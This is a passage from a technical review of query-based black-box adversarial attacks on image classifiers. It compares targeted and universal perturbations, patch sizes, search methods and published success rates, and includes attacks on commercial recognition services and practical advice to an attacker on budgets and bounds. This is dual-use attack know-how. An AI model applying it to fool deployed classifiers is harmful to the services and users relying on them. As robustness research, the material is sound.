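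|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,575 | 3.75 | Within reach | Out of reach |
| 8 | 784 | 10 | Within reach | Out of reach |
| 20 | 125 | 25 | Within reach | Within reach |
| 32 | 49 | 40 | Within reach | Within reach |
| 224 | 1 | 280 | Within reach | Within reach |

The attacker would need a bound of 0.075 to reach the target with the 8-pixel patch and 0.2 with the 3-pixel patch. A bound of 0.2 allows changes of 51 brightness levels, which would be easy to see.

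The difference in difficulty between targeted and untargeted attacks grows with the number of classes. Suppose the wrong labels score 15 points below the correct one on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The nearest of 999 wrong labels would then be about 3 points behind, but the nearest of 9 would be about 9.5 points behind. Adding classes therefore makes an untargeted attack easier, while a randomly chosen target stays about 15 points behind.

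Cancellation also varies from label to label. With 27 free values, the reachable change would typically differ from its average by about 15%, compared with about 1% for 3,072 values. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular label and can't switch to whichever label loses least to cancellation, as an untargeted attacker can.

Targeted perturbations are also harder to find when they must be universal. Unlike a linear classifier's weights, a network's gradient changes from one photograph to the next, so a single perturbation can exploit only what many of these gradients have in common. An untargeted universal perturbation has more freedom, because it can give a photograph of a dog one wrong label and a photograph of a car another.

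A small space can be very effective for an untargeted attack because any wrong label counts as success. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) identifies a small space of directions along which the decision boundary curves. Random vectors from that space, without further search, fooled LeNet, a small network, on nearly 85% of CIFAR-10 images. A targeted attack would have to give all those images the same label.

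### Targeted universal attacks with repeated patches

Willmott and colleagues adapted both of their universal attacks to target a chosen label. The attacker tries to increase the target label's score minus the correct label's score. If the correct label is unknown, the attacker can substitute the highest-scoring label other than the target, so unlabelled photographs can also be used. An attack succeeds on a photograph only if the network assigns the target label after the change but not before.

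On ImageNet, with the same ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, the best patch width for CMA-ES rose from 3 to 20 pixels, which increased the search dimension from 27 to 1,200. For gradient estimates, the best width rose from 8 to 32 pixels and the dimension from 192 to 3,072. If the signs were random, the reachable change would rise from 1/75 to 1/11 of the full value for CMA-ES and from 1/28 to 1/7 for gradient estimates.

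The larger patches also allow lower-frequency waves, and a 32-pixel patch has room for a small shape or a coarse texture that resembles the target class. Willmott and colleagues stopped limiting the gradient attack's test directions to low-frequency waves. For all three datasets, they list the canonical basis in their settings, which changes one patch value at a time. In the main text, they also mention using the full Fourier basis.

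The results for ResNet-50 cover three target labels:

| Target label | Search | Patch | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocarina | CMA-ES | 20×20 pixels | 40 million | 20.6% |
| Ocarina | Gradient estimates | 32×32 pixels | 4 million | 44.5% |
| Panpipe | Gradient estimates | 32×32 pixels | 4 million | 51.3% |
| Terrapin | Gradient estimates | 32×32 pixels | 4 million | 51.9% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 66% for targeted ImageNet attacks with two queries per photograph, but none of these results is that high. The figure matches only the average for MNIST, 66.8%.

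In the targeted attack, CMA-ES used 1,000 times as many queries as in the untargeted attack, and gradient estimation used 50 times as many. Willmott and colleagues accept that these numbers are impractical for a real attacker. The 40 million queries for CMA-ES are also hard to reconcile with one query per photograph. The paper counts about 14 million additional ImageNet images, so each would have been used almost three times.

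Willmott and colleagues suggest that small patches may be too restrictive to contain a targeted universal perturbation. This seems likely, because a search over fewer values should be less likely to run out of queries. However, they don't report success rates for the small patches or a white-box attack confined to them, so the search may have missed a solution.

### Targets that are hard even without a restriction

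On MNIST, Willmott and colleagues let the gradient attack change all 784 pixel values separately, with a bound of 0.3. It turned 100% of the other digits into an 8 but only 1.9% into a 1, a failure that restricting the space can't have caused. A universal perturbation can add the strokes that make many digits look like an 8. To make them look like a 1, it would have to remove strokes that appear in different places on different images, which may explain the difference.

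CMA-ES found no successful targeted perturbations on MNIST. According to the main text, it searched the full image, as the gradient attack did, so the gradient attack's results prove that solutions existed for most digits and that CMA-ES must have missed them. CMA-ES had worked well on MNIST in the untargeted setting, but there it had only 49 values to set.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because, according to the main text, targeted attacks used no tiling, but the supplement lists a 4×4-pixel patch for CMA-ES. If the supplement is right, CMA-ES gave an average of 28.3% of the images a chosen label by varying only 48 values, under a bound of 16/255. Its success rate ranged from 2.6% for "airplane" to 71.2% for "bird". Attacks using gradient estimates, which the supplement lists with a full-size perturbation, had an average success rate of 51.9%, ranging from 14.0% for "horse"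 to 83.5% for "frog".

Small patches would then be much less of an obstacle on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. This would be consistent with the random-sign estimate, in which a patch 4 pixels wide keeps 1/8 of the reachable change because only 64 such patches fit in an image 32 pixels wide. That estimate depends more on the patch width relative to the image than on the number of free values.

*Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) uses cosine waves to build targeted universal perturbations. The attack works like SimBA-DCT but evaluates each change by its effect over a set of images. Waves that span the image can be combined to change each region differently, which a repeated patch can't do. This may be useful for medical images, where the same anatomy often appears in roughly the same place.

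### Targeted attacks on a single photograph

Restricted targeted attacks work much better when the perturbation is for a single photograph. Meunier and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a random target for each of 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries. All the attacks below used a grid of 50 blocks per side, except the parsimonious attack, which refines its blocks as it runs.

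| Search | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Parsimonious attack | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
| Bandit | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy steps | 83.2% | 9,789 | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, values ±ε only | 64.2% | 8,957 | 4,619 |

Full CMA-ES succeeded on every image, so the grid contained a solution for each one. The failures of diagonal CMA-ES, the bandit attack and the Cauchy strategy therefore come from the search. The cause is less clear for the version limited to ±ε, because it can't submit intermediate values and some images may have no solution without them.

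The choice of algorithm matters much more here than in untargeted attacks on the same grid. Full CMA-ES beat the Cauchy strategy by 16.8 percentage points in targeted attacks but by only 1.9 in untargeted ones, even though the targeted attacks had ten times the query budget. Meunier and colleagues expected targeted attacks to need more precision and so to favour methods that adapt the step size for each value. An untargeted attack can often succeed through fast random exploration.

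The grid also leaves plenty of room for a successful perturbation. Each block covers about 36 pixels of a 299-pixel-wide image, so if the gradient signs within a block were random, the grid would still allow 1/6 of the change possible in the full space, about the same as a repeated 32-pixel-wide patch. Agreement between neighbouring gradient values should raise this fraction. This similarity suggests that Willmott and colleagues had much lower success rates mainly because they needed one perturbation to work on all photographs, although the networks and search methods also differ.

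Targeted low-frequency attacks on single images can succeed too, as the NES attack did on 98.6% of images with r = 1/2.

### Starting from a grey image

Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, made a targeted attack succeed with repeated patches by no longer requiring the result to look like a photograph. Their attack starts from a uniform grey image and tries to make Inception v3 assign a chosen label. It uses NES to estimate the gradient for one square region, then copies the update across the image. Pixel values can be anything from black to white.

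The experiment used all 1,000 ImageNet labels as targets. The comparison below includes NES attacks that changed every pixel separately, also starting from grey. All four attacks succeeded on every target.

| Attack from a grey image | ℓ∞ bound | Mean queries | Mean ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, full space | 0.05 | 3,948 | 0.050 |
| NES, full space | None | 3,770 | 0.169 |
| NES, repeated 64×64 patch | None | 1,959 | 0.169 |
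| NES, repeated 64×64 patch, with momentum | None | 1,701 | 0.167 |

Momentum averages each gradient estimate with earlier ones. Without it, the repeated patch still cut queries by 48% while the mean ℓ∞ change stayed the same, so the saving comes from the patch.

A grey image is also a much easier starting point than a photograph, because it contains no object and the attacker doesn't have to overcome strong evidence for another label. Under the same bound of 0.05, targeted NES attacks on photographs took a median of 11,550 queries on the same network.

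Du and colleagues didn't test the patch with a norm bound. The average ℓ∞ change was 0.167, or about 43 brightness levels, but a smaller change might have worked, since nothing required the attack to keep the change small. Their results don't show whether a 64-pixel patch could reach every label within a bound of 0.05, especially when starting from a photograph.

Smaller patches didn't always save queries. On the first 20 ImageNet labels, all of them fish or birds, the attack averaged 1,344 queries with 32-pixel patches, 1,012 with 64-pixel patches, 1,408 with 128-pixel patches and 2,297 with 256-pixel patches. The smallest size was also less reliable, taking about 6,000 queries to reach "tench", a kind of fish. Across all 1,000 labels, with stronger momentum, the attack averaged 2,941 queries with 32-pixel patches and 1,734 with 64-pixel patches. Every attack still succeeded, so solutions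 existed for all the targets with the smaller patches, but the attack took longer to find them.

Du and colleagues also propose a way to choose the patch size during the attack. The attacker tries each size for a few steps, measures how much the entropy of the predicted probabilities changes, and keeps the size with the largest change. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many labels. Choosing the size takes 200 queries. The attack then averaged 1,945 queries over all the labels, more than the 1,701 for a fixed 64-pixel patch but fewer than for the 32-pixel patch.

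Their attacks on two commercial services, Clarifai's food detector and Baidu's animal identifier, are easier in another way. These services return only a short list of labels, so the attacker first pushes "non-object" off the list and then picks a target from the labels that remain. The attacker can't choose the target in advance, but it is a label that the service already rates as plausible.

### Targeted attacks that see only labels

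When the classifier returns only labels, it is harder to tell why an attack failed. Shukla and colleagues ran targeted attacks with Bayesian optimisation and constant blocks, using random targets and a limit of 1,000 queries.

| Dataset and attack | ℓ∞ bound | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.3 | 90.4% | 28 |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.3 | 26.2% | 130 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.05 | 70.4% | 76 |
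| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.1 | 48.9% | 149 |

The targeted attack succeeded much less often than the untargeted one on both datasets, even though its norm bound on CIFAR-10 was twice as large. The larger bound may partly explain why the targeted attack did better on CIFAR-10 than the untargeted result would suggest. In the targeted tests, Sign-OPT succeeded 2.4% of the time on MNIST and 3.5% on CIFAR-10, and OPT never succeeded.

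The query counts suggest that a larger budget would help only some of the remaining images. If every image had the same chance of success at each query, and 48.9% succeeded within 1,000 queries, successful attacks would average about 440 queries. The actual average was 149. Some images must therefore be easy to push to the target, while others are much harder or have no solution in the space. The search gives every failure the same score, so its results don't show which of the remaining images have a solution.

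Shukla and colleagues ran no targeted attacks on ImageNet. These would probably be much harder for this method, because a perturbation that produces a random wrong label has a one-in-999 chance of hitting the target with 1,000 classes, compared with one in nine with ten classes.

Many label-only attacks, like the boundary attack, avoid this blind search by starting from a photograph with the target label. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) introduces TEA, which first moves the target photograph towards the original image while preserving the photograph's prominent edges, then refines the result one patch at a time. When the query budget is small, TEA reduces the ℓ2 distance with over 70% fewer queries than earlier attacks. Its progress later levels off, but another attack can continue from its result.

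Edges depend on phase, the position of each wave's crests. Liu and colleagues' 2026 untargeted attack starts from a pattern with photograph-like frequencies. They say the lack of phase information is probably a weakness for targeted attacks. Because the pattern places the crests at random, it can disturb the current label without resembling any particular target. They suggest adding the phase of a photograph with the target label, but leave this for future work. They also note that the regions belonging to a chosen label are narrower and have more sharply curved boundaries.

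### More queries or a larger space

A universal targeted attack may still be worthwhile despite its lower success rate. On ResNet-50, the restricted NES attack averaged 17,558 queries per targeted image, so the 4 million queries that Willmott and colleagues used for one universal perturbation are enough for about 230 such attacks. For more images than that, the universal perturbation uses fewer queries in total, but it works on only about half of them and requires the same target for all.

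Before making millions of queries, an attacker would want to know whether the restricted space contains a solution. A white-box attack confined to that space can test this. In the experiment with low-frequency perturbations at r = 1/32, such an attack failed on 44% of images even though it was untargeted. A black-box attacker can't run this test on the network under attack, but could run it on a similar public network.

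If the target label's score is still rising when the queries run out, a larger query budget may be enough. If the score levels off early and several restarts stop at about the same value, the attacker should probably try a larger patch or a looser norm bound before adding more queries.
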